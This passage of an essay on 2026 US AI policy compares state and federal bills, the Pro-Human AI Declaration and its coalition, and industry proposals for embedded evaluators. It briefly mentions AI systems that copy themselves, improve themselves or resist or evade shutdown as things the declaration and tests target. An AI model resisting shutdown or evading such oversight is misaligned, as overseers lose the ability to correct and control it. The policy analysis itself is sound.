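Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Her outline of 19 November proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law would remain in force if it protects people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI systems to help build new models. Present-harm critics would keep their state laws, and future-risk advocates would get checks on one of the developments they fear most. Of the federal proposals in this record, this one comes closest to putting a shared aim into enforceable form.

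The bill may not pass. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trump has resisted broad federal oversight. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, and the Democrats have at least 259 and 56. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a panel in Washington on 1 December, neither Butler nor the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

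### A Utah bill with something for each side

Fiefia had already tried to put both concerns into one state law. His bill, HB 286, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required these developers to publish a public safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Any of them running a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Whistleblowers could have sued.

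The bill cleared a House committee with no votes against it. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate.

Protecting children is among the most popular causes in AI policy, but that popularity was not enough to overcome opposition from the president's party. Still, the bill doesn't seem to have hurt its author, Fiefia. In June, he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, though a local primary depends on many things besides AI. He plans to bring the proposal back.

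### From a statement on superintelligence to a bill

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 had one demand, a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The institute advertised how varied the signatories were. They included Hinton and Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, five Nobel laureates and several actors also signed.

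The mixture was of political views more than of the two groups of critics. None of those people is known mainly for work on discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of data workers. Anyone who thought superintelligence was impossible had an obvious reason not to sign. A year later, Common Dreams quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying that the risk was "the technofascists" and that no superintelligence was coming.

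In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which goes well beyond the statement. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and have that agency oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban could be dissolved, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The Act's ban would also be permanent, whereas the statement allows for its ban to be lifted.

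A bill has to define what it forbids, and the sponsors of this one have given two definitions of superintelligence. Their summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives a narrower definition from the sponsors, which requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The difference could decide whether a company may keep an existing model. The people who signed the 2025 statement did not have to choose between these definitions.

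The sponsors' summary of the bill contains little that would help people whom existing AI systems have wronged, and it doesn't mention discrimination, working conditions or welfare decisions. The bill still has support beyond the usual future-risk organisations. *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, cites scientists who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10 per cent. Sanders asks for the ban together with a national moratorium on data centres. An alliance has formed partly because the same politicians and organisations took up both causes.

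Some employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. It was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Democratic victory in November improved its chances, but many Democrats may prefer a milder law, and the same president would have to sign it.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

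The broadest joint text so far is a declaration of 33 principles (Dawn counted 34), released in March 2026. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, a Future of Life Institute press release, Hardin (2026) says that the declaration's supporters wrote it at several workshops and that the coalition then met in New Orleans to ratify it.

Many of the principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would be familiar to future-risk advocates. The declaration repeats the 2025 demand on superintelligence almost word for word. It calls for off-switches on powerful systems and rejects designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself without human involvement or resist shutdown. Other principles deal with harm that has already happened. They would bar companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, require tests for effects such as suicidal thoughts before a chatbot goes on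 sale, and hold developers and users of AI liable for what it does.

The declaration's supporters come from both sides. Unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA signed it, as did the consumer group Public Citizen. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute before she ran Signal, endorsed it alongside Bengio and Bannon. The 42 organisations shown on its website include ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Common Cause, which campaigns on democracy.

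Several of the best-known present-harm organisations are missing from that list, including AI Now, DAIR, EPIC and the digital-rights group Fight for the Future. The last three signed a separate joint statement that the AI Now Institute publicises. Two organisations, Ekō and the Economic Security Project, appear on both lists, so joining one coalition does not rule out joining the other. The missing groups may have objected to the declaration or its organisers, or perhaps nobody asked them to sign.

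One possible reason is that none of the text's 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias, the central complaint in the Dutch affair, or the people who label data. Work appears only in general terms, in principles about sharing prosperity and making major changes democratically. One principle could still help a claimant, because it would let people correct or delete what a system has inferred about them, which goes further than Colorado's law.

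*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is also easy to sign because signatories agree only "with the spirit" of its principles. A union, for example, can support it without promising to campaign against superintelligence. Ekō's petition for the declaration presents it mainly as a protest against billionaires, spying, propaganda and higher energy bills, while Hardin's press release stresses children, jobs and concentrated power. People can therefore sign the same text for different reasons, much as Sunstein described, but the text leaves open most of what a legislature would have to settle.

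One principle in the declaration says that societies must avoid AI monopolies, and another calls for independent oversight before anyone develops a highly autonomous system. Such oversight could favour large companies that can afford it. The declaration doesn't say how large a company may become, who would carry out the oversight, or which principle should take priority if they conflict.

Hardin also cites a poll in which 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. This is weak evidence of support for any particular law, since hardly anyone campaigns for the opposite. Shortly before the declaration came out, the institute launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. Signatures and advertisements may give politicians a reason to act, but they are not evidence that anyone has influenced a law. That would require finding a clause that legislators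 added, kept or dropped because of the campaign.

Supporters disagree about how to get from a broad alliance to such a law. Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, Republican organisers who work on AI risk, defend data-centre protests and modest bills as ways to build the coalition that will later regulate superintelligence. Shapira, who interviewed them in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, doubted that this would work quickly enough. His doubt is reasonable if the danger is only a few years away. But even HB 286, a fairly modest bill, failed, so a more drastic one would probably need the larger coalition the Steinhausers want.

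### A permanent coalition

Some of the same people have set up the Pro-Human AI Coalition to continue the work. It has more than 50 members on four continents. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, whose organisation Project Liberty wants to give people more control over their data. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages, design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", and work with countries other than the United States and China.

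Its members include groups that work on AI safety, such as AI Safety Asia, and others with wider interests, such as Aspen Digital and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Someone has to read each new draft of a bill and quickly find out which members can accept it, which a permanent body could do but a declaration can't.

Who runs the coalition may affect which drafts it accepts. Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, Ergo Impact, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar, and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The committee includes no trade union and no organisation that mainly represents people whom AI has harmed. It may still consider those people's interests, but if the coalition had to choose between an audit for catastrophic risk and a right to challenge a benefits decision, no committee member would have securing that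 right as its main job. The coalition has described areas of work but has not endorsed a particular bill on its website.

### When the companies asked to slow down

Employees of the AI companies raised the subject first. In July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere asked the US government to develop ways of slowing AI if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs of AI that improves itself.

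Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies should agree on rules for the pace of development, and that the United States should coordinate with China. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

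In 2023 the DAIR writers had treated warnings of this kind as a distraction, but Fight for the Future, which has campaigned for years against surveillance and military AI, took them seriously. Its director, Evan Greer, wrote in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people can't trust AI companies to regulate themselves but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. Greer wanted strict rules that address harm already done and prevent future harm. She described unregulated AI as an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

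The contrast shows that a group can take the danger seriously without accepting the companies' account of who should manage it. Because these are different organisations, it doesn't prove that present-harm critics in general have changed their minds. Greer also required that the rules not undermine open-source models or protect the largest companies from competition, a condition many future-risk advocates would find difficult.

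Amodei's plan could easily fail that condition. He asked for exemptions from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing on how much to produce or when. Companies may need such an exemption to slow down together, though Altman thought they could begin without one. An exemption would also let the leading firms make agreements without smaller rivals. Company leaders did not all ask for the same thing either. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the idea of independent auditors but wanted both closed and open models to thrive.

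Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a more detailed case against leaving the plan to the companies. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it.

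Pay is another difficulty. Karpf has seen entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at about $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that would have a strong reason to apply for one. If the evaluator earned a similar salary, the money would probably come from the company's investors. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

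A law could remove some of these problems, since a company can't withdraw from a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. But the Illinois Act, which requires an independent auditor, lets the developer choose and pay for one, and Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are still looking for a way around the same conflict of interest. Having the government assign auditors and pay them from an industry levy would answer more of Karpf's objection. Future-risk advocates should want this too, because an auditor who depends on the developer is no more reliable at finding dangerous models than biased ones.

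### Stopping a law and writing one

The table compares the campaigns as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Case | Kind of demand | Present-harm groups' part in the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Pass a binding state law | One of three sponsors campaigns on economic power | Vetoed |
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws | Block a federal measure | They had no text to write | Removed by 99 votes to 1 |
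| October 2025 statement | Principle with two conditions | No clear sign of any | A later bill proposes a permanent ban |
| Utah's HB 286 | Pass a binding state law | Unclear | Died in the state Senate |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 33 principles | Unions and consumer groups belonged to the coalition behind it | Many signatures, no law yet |
| Reworked FRONTIER Act | Pass a binding federal law | Unclear | Full text not yet published |

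The two groups' only clear victory was defeating a measure they both disliked. They needed to agree that one proposal was worse than current law, while supporters of SB 1047 or HB 286 had to agree on thresholds, duties and penalties, and then get past a governor or the White House. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of the alliance from other differences between the cases, including which party held power and how much the companies spent.

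Principles attracted more varied support than binding texts, probably because they left out the details that divide people. The declaration therefore helps identify who is willing to work together, but it is a poor guide to who would keep doing so if a bill limited open-weight models or restricted the first year's audits to catastrophic risk.

Helping to draft a bill should matter more than signing a statement, though there is little direct evidence of this. Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, but the bill said almost nothing about discrimination, so involving one present-harm group doesn't secure what another wants. Trahan's rewritten bill will be a better test. Its outline protects any state law that is "more protective" than the federal one, and someone will have to define that phrase. If a state required yearly tests for bias but no test of whether a model can evade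 shutdown, and the federal law required the reverse, neither law would plainly be more protective. A judge would have to choose between them unless the two groups had agreed on the wording beforehand.
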